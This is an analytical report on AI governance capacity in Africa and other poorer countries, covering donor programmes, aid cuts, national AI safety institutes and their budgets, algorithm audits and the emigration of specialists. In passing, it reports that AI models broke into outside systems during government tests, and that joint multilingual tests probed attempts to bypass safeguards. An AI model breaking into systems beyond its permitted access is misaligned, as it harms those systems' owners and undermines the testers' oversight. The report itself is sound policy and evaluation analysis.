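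Kenya's strategy mentions the risks of job losses, surveillance, disinformation, automated cyberattacks and biased systems. The government plans to write safety standards, audit compliance, and create a national AI risk and safety institute. It would require an ethical impact assessment for AI in the public sector and give citizens a way to complain, perhaps through the ombudsman. Together, these measures would add to most parts of governance capacity, though the legal powers would come last. Kenya intends to begin with light regulation and supervised trials, revise existing laws, and pass an AI act only as the technology matures there.

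Under the strategy, the government would judge progress on ethical AI partly by a fall in reported incidents, which could work against the complaints system. A working complaints system should at first produce more reports, because people who had nowhere to complain before will now use it. The easiest way for an official to lower the number would be to make complaints harder to file.

Kenya's government says that the country's AI sector relies heavily on international organisations and private companies, that this may limit its autonomy, and that the lack of government-funded research is a critical gap. The government also fears losing skilled people to better-paid jobs abroad. Its proposed remedies include an innovation fund drawn from the National Research Fund, tax incentives, and investment from pension funds and private companies.

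Kenya's strategy would cost far more than any of the foreign programmes behind it. *State of AI Policy in Africa 2025* (Onunwa and Shehu, 2025) gives its budget as about a billion dollars, roughly 12 times AI4D's entire five-year budget. The paper compares 20 countries on a 12-point scale and finds that more than half had published or drafted a strategy, but only a fraction had attached budgets, laws or ways of monitoring progress. Kenya scored well on funding but badly on enforcement and monitoring.

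The strategy's project tables give objectives, expected results and indicators, but not what each project will cost or which agency is responsible for it. It is unclear how much of the billion-dollar plan parliament has approved, how many specialists the government has hired, or whether it has started on the promised legislation. The OECD lists a nationwide AI curriculum among Kenya's initiatives, and the ICT ministry co-hosted the 2026 workshop, which French and British aid agencies helped fund. These steps are useful, but they don't give a regulator the staff to audit an AI system.

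The officials at that workshop described similar difficulties across the continent. Most of their countries already have regulators with relevant powers, but few of the regulators' staff can assess the risks of AI. The OECD concluded that where capacity is limited, enforcing existing laws better may be more effective than creating new institutions. If that is right, donors who measure their success by new strategies and policies are paying for the easier part, because a strategy takes a few consultants a year or two, while a competent inspectorate needs salaries every year.

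### FAIR Forward and South Africa's withdrawn draft

FAIR Forward works more closely with governments than AI4D does. AI4D mostly funds researchers, who may then advise a ministry, whereas GIZ's own staff sat on Kenya's committees. This probably gives Germany a better understanding of what officials need. It also makes the foreign role easier to see, because the strategy's annex lists names and employers.

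GIZ's *FAIR Forward Impact Report and Replication Kit* (2026) lists partners including Ghana's Data Protection Commission, South Africa's communications department, several universities and FCDO. GIZ also takes part in a network of AI policymakers from Rwanda, South Africa, Ghana, Kenya, Uganda, Indonesia and India, with the Global Center on AI Governance as its secretariat. The network held a closed meeting on infrastructure, regulation and safety at the AI summit in India in February 2026.

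The aid donors FCDO and IDRC set up a group of AI funders that includes GIZ and the Gates Foundation, partly to avoid paying for the same work twice. One result is an £8 million investment with Gates in African languages. Coordination saves time but makes the donors less independent of each other. A research group in Kampala that has fallen out with one donor may find that the others have already agreed on different priorities. The big safety philanthropists create a similar problem when they all fund the same organisations in Berkeley.

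South Africa also had help from these donors. Its communications department was a FAIR Forward partner, FCDO claimed that AI4D grantees had contributed to the country's strategy, and the Global Center on AI Governance carried out the readiness assessment for UNESCO. The government published a policy framework in 2024 and then prepared a draft national AI policy, which it withdrew in April 2026 because the draft cited works that did not exist.

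These connections do not show that donors caused the failure. FCDO's claim covers the year to March 2025, well before the withdrawal, and does not specify what the grantees contributed. GIZ's list of partners shows that the department worked with FAIR Forward on something, but not that FAIR Forward drafted this policy. Assigning responsibility would require knowing who wrote the passages with the invented references and who approved them. A vague record of involvement is no more reason to credit AI4D with Kenya's or Nigeria's strategy than to blame it for South Africa's draft.

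Checking whether a cited article exists takes a few minutes and no knowledge of AI, so more training in machine learning would not have prevented the mistake. The department needed people with the time and responsibility to check the draft before publication.

### Aid cuts in the United States and Britain

Global aid fell by 23% in 2025, according to the *Annual report 2025-26* (2026) of ICAI, the watchdog that scrutinises British aid. African officials at the OECD workshop named declining aid as one of the obstacles to carrying out their AI strategies.

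The United States dismantled its aid agency, USAID, in 2025. USAID had belonged to the AI funders' group and had agreed to help fund a project to give African researchers more computing power. AI4D's older programme description lists USAID as a source of additional funding, but the current one does not. It is unclear how much funding AI4D lost. By April 2025, IDRC was discussing extra money for computing with Canada's foreign ministry, so the project may have found another funder. Aid cuts had larger and better-documented effects in health than in AI.

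Britain is cutting its aid from 0.5% of national income to 0.3% by 2027. Bond (2025), a network of British aid charities, calculated that the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's programme budget would fall by a third, from £9.3 billion in 2024/25 to £6.19 billion in 2027/28. Bond has an interest in this budget because many of its members depend on it, but the figures come from the government's own plans.

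The UK government has so far not cut AI4D's headline budget. In February 2026, its *UK to champion how AI can supercharge growth, unlock new jobs* called AI4D a £58 million programme, £5 million more than FCDO's original commitment, although the two figures may not cover the same things. The announcement promised new support for AI in 40 African languages and a new observatory for responsible AI in Asia. FCDO has also started a programme on AI for scientific research, which FCDO's *Launching AI for development science breakthroughs* describes as building on AI4D. African governance work could still lose funding even if AI4D's total budget holds steady, because AI4D now has to cover more regions and more kinds of work.

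The published budgets don't show whether AI4D's funding is safe. Vota (2026), in *FCDO Promises to Halve the Digital Divide. Where Is the Money?*, found only one line for digital work in FCDO's allocations for the next three years: £70 million for its Global Tech directorate. The first year's share is £24 million, or about 0.35% of FCDO's programme aid. Vota could not confirm that this line includes AI4D. If it does, AI4D may take up about half of it. FCDO had paid out £6.5 million of AI4D's £53 million by April 2025, and spreading the rest evenly would use around £35 million over those three years.

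Vota also points out that a July 2026 policy paper names humanitarian aid, health, and climate and nature as Britain's spending priorities, but not digital development. An older digital strategy, in which Britain promised to help at least 10 countries build AI regulations by 2030, remains in force. He worries that African ministries will plan around such promises and discover too late that they are unfunded. Vota is a blogger who argues for more spending on digital development, and his searches could have missed unpublished plans. But his concern is reasonable, particularly since details of the cuts have been slow to appear. Bond's *New FCDO annual report lays bare devastating cuts to the poorest* (2026) complains that the government delayed publishing allocations by country until the last possible moment.

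Even if AI4D keeps its budget, the cuts could reduce the money that country offices give to AI policy work. Vota reports that FCDO's bilateral aid to Africa has fallen by 56% since 2024/25. FCDO's office in Ghana gave the Responsible AI Lab extra money for policy work. If that office has to choose between funding the lab's policy advice and funding a clinic, it will probably choose the clinic. No published evidence yet shows that an African AI regulator or policy group has closed because of British cuts. AI4D is due to end in March 2029, a year before Kenya's strategy ends.

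United Nations proposals do not yet offer a clear replacement for shrinking foreign aid. In September 2024, the UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI recommended a global fund to help countries that lack computing power, data and skills. The same month, member states asked the Secretary-General for options for voluntary financing, which would not oblige any government to pay. It is unclear whether the fund has raised any money, and many of the rich countries that would be asked to contribute are now reducing their aid.

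## Government AI safety institutes and the countries without one

African governments that lose foreign aid for AI policy would have to pay for the expertise themselves, as some richer governments already do. In November 2023, Britain and the United States announced the first AI safety institutes, which are public bodies that study or test advanced AI systems. Others soon followed. Nine countries and the European Union now belong to an international network whose members try to agree on how to test these systems. Kenya is the only member without a comparable institute.

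### The network and its members

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes started in November 2024. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The British and American institutes had dropped "safety" from their own names earlier that year. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists the members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Britain coordinates the network in 2026.

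The network's first best-practice guide, finished around the time of its July 2026 meeting in Seoul, is for outside organisations that test AI models. It covers how to choose benchmarks, make results comparable, and draw out a model's full capabilities. Members with more staff probably have more influence over such guidance. NIST (2026), the American standards agency, reported that the preliminary consensus behind the guide reflected many of the efforts of its own Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and that CAISI would continue to advocate for American interests in the network. The institutes of Singapore, Canada and France wrote follow-up papers on open questions. Kenya did not write one, but neither did several richer members.

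Sources disagree about how many members belong to the Global South. Kenya's technology envoy, Philip Thigo, said at a February 2026 event that Kenya was the only one (Digital Watch, *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network*, 2026). *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) counts two, Kenya and Singapore, out of eleven members, although the official list has ten. It defines the Global South by region and includes all of Southeast Asia, so Singapore qualifies despite its wealth. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) also requires a history of social and economic marginalisation, which makes Singapore a debatable case. Kenya is the only one of the ten official members that the World Bank classes as low- or middle-income.

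The members' budgets also differ greatly. The British figures come from the annual report of the science and technology department (DSIT), Civil Service World's *Spending Review* and Mint's opinion piece *AI oversight*. The American figures come from Gates and Szakal's *NIST Budget Update* (2026), the Japanese from the Cabinet Office, and the Australian from the Parliament of Australia's *Table Request from Canavan to Secretary DISR*. Canada announced its figures in 2024 and Singapore in 2022.

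| Member | Funding | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | £240 million awarded in 2025; about £66 million a year | About 200 (September 2025), more than 100 of them technical by 2025–26 |
| United States | $11.0 million (2026); $28.0 million requested for 2027 | Unclear |
| Canada | C$50 million over five years (2024) | Unclear |
| Singapore | S$50 million for the centre that became the institute (2022) | Unclear |
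| Australia | A$29.8 million over four years from 2025–26, then A$7.9 million a year | Still recruiting at its launch |
| Japan | ¥380 million (supplementary budget for fiscal 2024) | 31, including people on loan from other bodies |

France's institute brings together existing public bodies, so its costs are hard to separate from theirs. Comparable figures for South Korea and the EU are unclear. The £66 million figure comes from the press, but it is consistent with the official award.

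Britain spends about eight times as much on its AI safety institute as the United States does. The British figure is about 35 times the Japanese one at the Cabinet Office's exchange rate, but the Japanese figure comes from a supplementary budget that may not cover all of the institute's costs. Galdon Clavell and Magaard put the institutes' average budget at $10 million, which hides most of this variation.

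Several governments plan to spend more. Britain announced another £120 million for its institute in October 2026, after AI models had broken into outside systems during tests, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Asia News Network's *Japanese government plans to double staff tasked with checking AI safety* (2025) reported that Japan planned to double its institute's staff. Japan's prime minister has since spoken of a staff of about 200, according to JD Supra's *Post Election Japan*.

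Public money does not always create lasting posts. Australia has promised its institute annual funding beyond the first four years, but the growth of the US centre, CAISI, depends on Congress. IFP, a Washington think tank that wants a larger CAISI, estimates that the centre has about $15 million for 2026, including part of a $10 million loan from a government technology fund. Japan's institute draws on 12 ministries and agencies and five related organisations (Japan AI Safety Institute, 2026). Staff on loan from ministries can bring useful contacts, but they may later return to their old jobs.

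Governments steer the institutes they fund, much as philanthropists may steer their grantees. NIST's March 2026 update lists CAISI's focus areas as spreading AI through the American economy, promoting American AI abroad, tracking competition with China, and protecting American systems. Britain's October announcement emphasised cyberattacks and biological threats. An elected government has a better claim than a foreign donor to choose such priorities, but they are still national priorities, and a country such as Kenya has little reason to want help promoting American AI.

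### India, Singapore and China

India, Singapore and China all pay for at least some of their own AI safety work, but they organise it differently. Comparing them can show what domestic funding makes possible, but it cannot isolate the effects of that funding because the countries also differ in other ways. Singapore is small and very rich, India is a lower-middle-income country with a large software industry, and China develops some of the world's best AI models.

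India announced its institute in January 2025. It follows a hub-and-spoke design, in which a small central body coordinates projects at universities and other partners. The institute is part of the national AI mission, which has a budget of about $1.25 billion over five years. The mission originally allocated 204.6 million rupees (about $2.5 million) to its "safe and trusted AI" programme, or 0.2% of the total, and more than 40% to computing. The institute's own budget is unclear.

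The programme's early projects covered bias, privacy, explanations of AI decisions, methods for auditing algorithms, and ways to remove the influence of specific data from a trained model. A later round added deepfake detection. Most of this work counts as AI safety in the broad sense. The programme has mainly produced research projects and tools rather than published tests of the most advanced models, and it funds projects more readily than permanent research posts. But the partner universities would remain if the central body closed.

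India is not a member of the network, but it has influence. It hosted the global AI summit in February 2026, where major AI companies agreed to share data on how people use their models and to develop tests in more languages. Abhishek Singh, who leads India's AI mission, said that most existing tests were mainly in English, although India has 22 official languages. The commitments reflect his government's priorities, but they are voluntary. India probably obtained them more because of its market size and its role as host than because of the few million dollars it had set aside for safety research.

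Singapore made an existing research centre at Nanyang Technological University its AI safety institute in 2024. The centre had started in 2022 with S$50 million of public money for research on trustworthy technology, so only part of that sum was for AI safety. This gave the institute existing staff and links to the government's technology regulator.

Singapore has used this base to help lead the network's joint tests. In one exercise, members tested two openly available models in ten languages, including Malay, Telugu and Kiswahili. They translated more than 6,000 prompts on subjects such as crime, privacy and attempts to bypass safeguards, then compared human judgements of the answers with another AI model's. Both the strength of the safeguards and the reliability of the AI judge varied by language and type of harm. A later exercise tested AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision.

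Singapore's institute also wrote the network's paper on testing whole AI systems, which include the data, software and people around a model. A small country can influence a technical network if it can pay specialists to organise the work. Singapore's language needs may have shaped its priorities as much as its funding source did.

In China, several public institutions share the work. In 2025 they joined under the name China AI Safety and Development Association. China has no single institute with a comparable budget, and its total public spending on safety research is unclear. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh led *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a report for the China-based World Internet Conference. The report's writing group included the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and a Beijing laboratory for "superalignment",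 which means keeping control of AI systems much more capable than people.

The report describes fragmentation among national rules as a danger and proposes a system centred on the United Nations. It closely covers both development gaps between countries and the loss of control over AI, which is a central concern of American safety donors. Chinese researchers evidently did not need those donors' money to take loss of control seriously, although they read the same literature and work with foreign colleagues, such as the report's other leader, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who is at Cambridge.

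Foreign philanthropists would find it difficult to fund a Chinese equivalent of Condor Camp. Under a law in force since 2017, a foreign non-profit must register an office with the police and find an approved Chinese sponsor, or file each temporary activity through a Chinese partner. A non-profit that does neither may not pay people or organisations in mainland China to carry out activities for it. Exchanges between universities or scientific institutes fall under separate rules, which leaves more room for academic collaboration.

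These limits keep Chinese groups from depending on foreign donors but make them more dependent on the state, because a group that displeases officials has few other sources of money. China's large output of AI safety papers probably owes more to public funding of science and the size of the country's universities than to these limits.

China has also used its resources to create an international organisation outside the network. In July 2026, representatives of 29 countries, including Ethiopia, signed the founding agreement of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, according to *Ethiopia commits to enhanced global AI cooperation with WAICO membership* (2026) by Xinhua, China's state news agency. The organisation has nearly three times as many founding members as the network has members, but signing an agreement takes much less capacity than testing a model.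 It is unclear what money or technical help Ethiopia will receive.

Domestic funding seems to have helped Singapore, China and India pursue their own priorities. Whether it created permanent posts is less certain, because the number of permanent staff is unclear. Singapore and China turned public investment into international influence in different ways, and India had considerable influence despite its small safety budget. A low-income country without Singapore's wealth or India's market could not expect the same results from spending the same amount.

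### What Kenya has gained from membership

Kenya was a founding member of the network but had no institute like those of the other members. Its clearest benefit so far has come from joint testing, which included Kiswahili and gave Kenyans evidence about a language that American companies' tests can easily neglect. Membership also gives Kenyan officials access to specialists and a place in discussions of common methods. The AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* records that network members now agree tests should consider different languages and cultures. Kenya may have contributed to that conclusion, but so may Singapore, Japan and others.

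A country can hold a seat in the network without having the staff and computers to test models at home. At a panel in New Delhi that AI Safety South Africa helped to run, Thigo said that most African governments lacked both comprehensive AI policies and the technical talent to implement them. He wanted African scientists to have access to models for safety research and governments to become better at negotiating with large technology companies. Digital Watch's *Toward Collective Action* (2026) also reports his view that many officials think AI means ChatGPT. His comments were about Africa generally, but they describe much of what Kenya would need to take a fuller part in the network.

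Kenya's strategy promises a national AI risk and safety institute, but the institute still has no legal basis. Okolo and Raji describe a 2023 bill, then pending, that would create a professional society for robotics and AI and license work in these fields. Critics thought the bill was too narrow and weak on enforcement. Even if it passed, it would create a licensing body rather than an institute that tests models.

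Kenya could start smaller. France's paper for the network advises evaluators with limited resources to first identify the decision a test will inform, then run a light test to see whether a deeper one is worthwhile. For example, before buying a chatbot, a Kenyan hospital could check whether it recognises emergencies described in the languages patients speak. At the launch of the Global South Network in New Delhi, Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation cited a phrase for a pregnant woman's waters breaking that literally means "thrown away water". A chatbot that misunderstood the phrase could put the patient in danger.

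The New Delhi panellists also favoured making safety checks part of government purchasing. Companies want access to African markets, so governments could ask for test results before signing a contract. This requires less technical capacity than testing a frontier model, but someone in the ministry still has to know which results to request and when to refuse to buy. Chinasa Okolo, a panellist, thought African safety institutes should provide independent testing but be designed differently from the American one.

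### Public-sector systems that nobody audits

Galdon Clavell and Magaard argue that the institutes focus on the wrong part of AI for much of the world. Governments already use algorithms to decide who receives welfare, which children may be at risk, and which hospital patients need attention. Researchers have documented 234 public-sector algorithms in Latin America alone, but Galdon Clavell and Magaard found fewer than twenty published independent audits or assessments of deployed systems in ten years across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia.

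One of their own audits examined a model that scored 3.9 million children in a Latin American country for the risk of rights violations. Its developers reported a ranking score of 0.94, meaning a 94% chance that the model rates a randomly chosen child who was later separated from their family as higher risk than one who was not. But at the threshold the government used for alerts, the model caught only 73% of the children who were separated. About three children in 1,000 were separated, so among 3.9 million children the model would miss roughly 3,000 of about 12,000 separated children.

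The model also scored children aged 16 and 17, although its developers had left that age group out of training and testing. It predicted whether a child would enter a protection programme, rather than whether the child would be harmed, because programme entry was the easiest outcome to predict. A child whose case had never reached the authorities could therefore look safe. The auditors delivered their report in March 2020, but the institutions that commissioned it never published it. It is unclear whether anyone fixed the model.

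The other example is Robot Laura, a system that warns Brazilian hospitals when patients may be deteriorating. Its warnings were correct 68% of the time for men aged 18 to 39 and 39% of the time for women of the same age. It was also more likely to miss younger women who were in danger. The Inter-American Development Bank funded and published the audit that measured this. An institute in London that tested only a general-purpose model would have found neither of these problems.

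The count of fewer than twenty leaves out private audits, including two by Galdon Clavell and Magaard's own organisation, Eticas. It also leaves out a Chilean university laboratory's assessments of more than a dozen public-sector models since 2021, because the laboratory publishes summaries instead of full audits. Eticas has carried out thirteen lighter assessments in Africa and Asia with GIZ's FAIR Forward programme, including one of a Kenyan chatbot for finding government services. Some systems have had useful scrutiny without a published audit, but most of the 234 Latin American systems have probably not been examined, even on a generous count.

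Eticas sells the kind of work the paper recommends, and Galdon Clavell is president of an international association of algorithm auditors. The paper's main proposal is that development banks, aid agencies and foundations should make independent evaluation, with published results, a condition of any AI funding they give. It argues that the gap is fundamentally a funding problem, because auditors will appear once someone pays for audits.

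Their own evidence suggests that money would solve only part of the problem. Amnesty International tried to audit a system used for welfare decisions in the Indian state of Telangana but could not get access to it. Amnesty had money and expertise, but no power to make the state cooperate. Galdon Clavell and Magaard also say that their hardest constraint is institutional, because an agency may lack the people or authority to act on an audit's findings. Funders could make access a condition of paying for a system, but this would not cover systems that a government buys with its own money. Brazil's national AI plan commits about $4.25 billion through 2028, with less than 0.5% for oversight and governance, so domestic budgets can neglect this work as well.

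The paper overstates how narrow the institutes are when it says that none is designed to examine systems already in use. Australia's AI Safety Institute aims to test applications as well as models and to help regulators respond to emerging harms. Members of the network agree that evaluators should test whole systems, but have not yet agreed how. The paper also treats the International AI Safety Report as the network's first report, but a separate panel of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio produced it. Still, these corrections do not mean that a Latin American child-protection agency has an auditor for its AI systems.

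### Why the institutes concentrate on frontier models

Frontier testing is expensive, and few governments can do it. IFP estimates that CAISI needs $26 million a year for a limited version of its tasks and $84 million for all of them. Most of the cost is staff. IFP assumes about $350,000 a year for each technical specialist, including overheads, because the centre competes with AI companies to hire them. Testers must also try many ways of prompting and equipping a model, then read long records of its work, because a poor result may only mean that they used it badly.

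Even the $26 million version would exceed AI4D's average annual budget. Salaries would be lower in Nairobi, but it would still make little sense for each poorer country to repeat every test. A model that helps a user make a biological weapon is dangerous in Kenya as well as in Britain. The British institute has already tested more than 30 advanced models, and it has released its testing software, Inspect, for anyone to use.

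Sharing has limits, however. In its paper for the network, Canada argues for as much openness as possible but accepts that evaluators should withhold details that would help people make weapons or carry out cyberattacks. Some British tests also depend on access agreements with AI companies. It is unclear whether Kenya sees unpublished results that non-members do not. A regulator that receives only a short summary must largely trust the foreign institute that wrote it.

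Test results can fail to transfer between settings as well as between languages. A model that passes a general test may perform badly with a clinic's incomplete records. Cost is therefore a good reason for rich countries to do most of the frontier testing and share their findings, but a weaker reason to leave local systems untested, especially since Eticas describes its audits as small jobs on modest budgets. A country like Kenya might do best to rely on others for most frontier tests and spend its own money on testing AI in local languages and public services. The proposed Brazilian institute is meant for a country in a similar position.

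### The Global South Network for Trustworthy AI

On 20 February 2026, research and civil society groups launched the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI at the summit in New Delhi. Urvashi Aneja, who runs the Indian research group Digital Futures Lab, argued that many countries were unlikely to have a safety institute soon, and that local organisations could find problems that laboratory tests miss. The other founding partners are IIT Madras's centre for responsible AI, the Global Center on AI Governance, ITS Rio, and the International Innovation Corps, which began at the University of Chicago. The Global South network is separate from the governments' network, and its members have no official powers.

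The new network planned five projects for its first year: tests in more languages, a classification of harms to women, guidelines for government purchasing, better evaluation methods, and AI tools for health workers. The work on evaluation methods was to include effects on jobs. These projects are much closer to the African white paper's agenda than to that of the large American safety donors, and most concern systems already in use. It is unclear how much of the work the partners have finished.

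It is also unclear who funds the network. Singh described support from the Indian government but did not give a sum. The government's AI mission had earlier chosen one founder, Digital Futures Lab, for a related project on gender bias in farming models. Another founder, the Global Center on AI Governance, relies on British and Canadian aid, foundations and technology companies. Gates Foundation and Microsoft staff spoke at the launch, and Digital Watch reports that Microsoft committed to infrastructure investment and data sharing. This does not establish that either organisation pays the network's core costs.

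Who funds the network will affect what it can credibly do. Microsoft could provide data that outsiders would struggle to obtain, but it also sells AI systems that the network might evaluate. Government support could give the network access to public services but make it awkward to criticise them. A published list of funders, with amounts and conditions, would help ministries judge the network's advice.

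At the launch, Balaraman Ravindran of IIT Madras noted that similar networks were forming in Africa, in China and through the United Nations, and said he wanted them to coordinate instead of competing. Each new network can mean more meetings and reports for a small research group. A shared collection of tests in African and Asian languages would be more useful than another network, because a hospital or regulator could use it without joining one.

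## Whether trained experts leave, and what follows when they do

A regulator that uses another country's AI tests still needs someone who can interpret the results. Foreign-funded training can produce people with that skill, but it can also help them leave. The main AI safety fellowships do not appear to publish how many fellows from poorer countries go home afterwards, so the best evidence comes from other professions. Studies of nurses and programmers suggest that the chance to emigrate can leave a country with more skilled people than before. Research on doctors in Mozambique suggests that a government can still lose experienced staff, often to foreign-funded organisations in the same country.

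### Alumni of AI safety fellowships

*Where do AI safety fellows go?*, the broadest count of alumni, covers 647 LinkedIn profiles from nine fellowships, including 218 from MATS, 118 from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) and 84 from ERA, a British programme. About 80% still worked in AI safety, most of them for non-profits. The author produced that figure quickly, using AI tools and personal judgement, and describes it as a rough indication. The author also estimates that the profiles cover only a third to a half of all alumni. A commenter suggested that people who had left the field would be less likely to mention a fellowship on their profile, which would make the 80% too high.

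The published results do not include alumni's home countries or current locations. But LinkedIn profiles usually list a location and past universities, so the same dataset could probably give a rough estimate of how many alumni have moved.

MATS has published more about its alumni than most training programs have. In its recruitment notice, *Apply to MATS Summer 2026*, it reports that about 80% of its 446 alumni work in AI safety or security. In the third quarter of 2025, MATS surveyed 123 alumni about their employers, publications and later funding. It grouped employers by type, not by country, and treats the results as an upper limit on its impact because successful alumni were more likely to reply. Respondents most often named better research skills (32 people) and a stronger CV (30) as benefits, and fellows can take both back to their home countries. Professional connections (24) and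 a mentor's reference (21) are probably more useful in Berkeley than in Nairobi.

MATS also tracks applicants' gender and race, but its *Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?* does not cover nationality. ERA's *Alumni outcomes* names 27 of more than 200 fellows. Nearly all of their employers are American or British, and none is in a low- or middle-income country. However, ERA chose them as success stories, and some presumably grew up in Britain or the United States. GovAI's *DC Winter Fellowship 2027* mentions alumni in government, think tanks, AI companies and universities, but gives no numbers.

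MATS could test whether fellowships cause emigration by comparing its fellows with applicants who narrowly missed a place. It could identify those applicants because its mentors rank the finalists and put some on waiting lists. About 2,200 people applied for its summer 2026 programme, and about 120 received offers. The comparison would need several years of applicants, because a single year might include too few people from poorer countries to detect an effect, and some people on the waiting lists would join other fellowships.

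### AI researchers' migration and visa rules

Better data exist for AI researchers in general. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual collection of statistics, finds that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, and by 80% in the last year. These figures imply that for every 100 people who moved in 2017, about 55 moved in 2024 and 11 in 2025. The chart in Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* shows net flows (arrivals minus departures), so part of the fall may come from more people leaving the United States. It is unclear how much visa rules contributed to the fall.

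The United States still has about 220,500 AI authors and inventors, compared with 50,500 in second-ranked India, according to ETV Bharat's *India Holds World's 2nd Largest AI Talent Pool* (2026). India also had the largest net outflow in 2025 among the 19 countries with flow data, a group that leaves out most poorer countries. ThePrint gives India's figure as -16.9, against -7.1 for Canada and -2.4 for Germany. The unit is unclear, so these numbers are useful mainly for ranking the countries.

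Visa rules also affect who can attend a fellowship. MATS's *Frequently asked questions* says that MATS provides J-1 exchange visas for people from outside the United States, can usually offer a place in London to those who have trouble getting an American visa, and considers remote participation case by case. An earlier version said that people from countries in the American visa waiver programme could get clearance in three days, while others needed a visa that could take much longer, depending on their country. The waiver covers mostly rich countries, so a German could get to Berkeley more easily than a Kenyan with the same skills.

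Some programmes do not admit foreigners who need a visa. GovAI's summer 2026 fellowship in Washington required permission to work in the United States, according to a third-party listing, AI Safety Tracker's *GovAI DC Summer Fellowship 2026*. Such a rule keeps the fellowship from drawing people away from poorer countries, but it also denies those people the training.

There seems to be no comparable evidence on how British visa rules affect fellows. MATS's use of London as a fallback suggests that some people find Britain easier to enter, at least for a short programme. It is unclear whether they also find it easier to stay there.

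To work in the United States for longer, many graduates need an H-1B, a skilled-worker visa with an annual cap. The economist Nicolas Morales explained in an interview with the Richmond Fed (2024) that the visa lasts six years, and that Indians wait so long for permanent residence that some have to go home when it runs out. Morales (2025) discusses a proposal to charge employers $100,000 for each graduate they hire on this visa. He thinks some firms might respond by moving work to India or Canada, as earlier research found firms did when they struggled to get H-1B workers.

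In *Revised Version of H-1B Wage Gap Paper Available*, Borjas is less sure that a fee would matter. He estimates that H-1B workers earn 15.5% less than comparable Americans, so employers might save enough on wages to pay the fee. Other economists have criticised his estimate. If Morales is right, tighter rules would keep more programmers in India, but many of them would still work for American companies.

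### Three ways to lose a specialist

A specialist who stays in India but works for an American company is still unavailable to an Indian ministry. The next table separates three kinds of loss.

| What the specialist does | What the home country loses | What it may keep |
|---|---|---|
| Moves abroad | Her daily work, teaching and taxes | Money she sends home, foreign contacts, and her experience if she returns |
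| Works remotely for a foreign employer | Her working hours and a say in what she studies | Her spending, some taxes, and someone whom local groups can consult |
| Leaves a ministry or university for a foreign-funded organisation at home | Her official authority and her knowledge of the institution | A specialist who may still work on national problems |

An alumni survey could easily miss some of these losses. A useful one would record where people live, who employs them and who employed them before.

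Experts who leave government for another job in the same country can weaken governance capacity as much as those who emigrate. A former official at a think tank can advise the regulator, but she can no longer order a company to hand over its test results.

### Nurses in the Philippines and programmers in India

Many skilled people leave some poor countries. *Brain drain or brain gain?* (Batista, Han and colleagues, 2025), a review in *Science*, reports that 18% of people with bachelor's degrees from low-income countries live in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. A third of the doctors who trained in Ghana have emigrated. These numbers do not show how many doctors Ghana would have if nobody could leave, because some people train in the hope of emigrating and then stay. The review therefore concentrates on studies that use visa changes, lotteries and similar events to isolate the effect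 of emigration.

In 2000, the United States made many more visas available to foreign nurses, and in early 2007 the extra visas suddenly ran out. *Medical Worker Migration and Origin-Country Human Capital* (Abarcar and Theoharides, 2024) compares provinces of the Philippines that had long sent many nurses abroad with provinces that had sent few. Nursing enrolment rose more in the first group after 2000 and fell back after 2007. Because enrolment followed the visa changes so closely, a general trend in education is unlikely to explain the pattern.

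About 7,000 Filipino nurses moved to the United States in 2006, up from fewer than 2,000 in 2000. Enrolment in nursing degrees rose much more, from 90,000 to over 400,000. In their 2021 draft, Abarcar and Theoharides estimate that, because of the change, the average high-migration province gained 294 newly licensed nurses a year while 32 more nurses left, or about nine new nurses for each additional emigrant.

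About 38% of the extra nursing candidates passed the licensing exam, compared with 58% of candidates before the change, perhaps because the students were weaker or because the new courses were worse. Most of the extra students had switched from other subjects and would have gone to university anyway, but more of them finished their degrees, so the total number of graduates also rose.

The gains also depended on whether colleges could expand. Most of the growth came from existing private colleges that added nursing courses. In provinces where fewer colleges could do this, enrolment barely changed.

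Many new graduates did not find ordinary nursing jobs. The government hired 20,000 for a temporary programme, partly to fill shortages in areas that sent few nurses abroad. Other nurses paid hospitals to let them volunteer, and some graduates went to work in call centres. It is unclear whether they would have done better in the subjects they gave up.

In *The IT Boom and Other Unintended Consequences of Chasing the American Dream*, Khanna and Morales (2025) found a similar response in India. They used changes in the H-1B cap and in American demand for workers, along with records of degrees and careers. When the chance of getting to the United States rose, more Indians studied computer science and took computing jobs. In figures that Batista and colleagues cite, a 10% rise in the American earnings of Indian workers raised IT employment in India by 5.8%.

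The visa cap kept many of these people at home, and others returned when their visas expired. They helped staff India's IT industry, which eventually overtook America's in exports. Khanna and Morales also estimate that the average worker gained in both countries, though some groups lost. That estimate comes from an economic model, so it depends more on assumptions than their finding about degrees does.

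Emigrants can also share what they learn. In one study in the *Science* review, the return of a US-trained African scientist led colleagues who had never left to publish 12% more. Fulbright scholarships, which pay for study in the United States, require fellows to go home afterwards. In another study, researchers in the home countries cited returned fellows 90% more often than they cited a comparison group. AI fellowships could adopt a similar rule, or offer to pay for a post at home afterwards.

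Losing trained experts can do more harm at first than later. After workers with degrees began leaving the European Union's new eastern members, labour costs there rose by 7% and productivity fell by 6%. These effects faded as firms adjusted. A ministry may find it harder to adjust because it usually cannot raise pay or reorganise as freely as a firm.

### The arithmetic of gain and loss

An invented example shows how a country can gain from emigration. Suppose 100 people a year would train as AI specialists if none could leave. The chance of a job abroad raises that number to 150, and 30% of them emigrate. That leaves 105, five more than if none could leave. Small changes in the assumptions can turn the gain into a loss.

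| Invented case | Trained | Left | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can leave | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Training rises by half and 30% leave | 150 | 45 | 105 |
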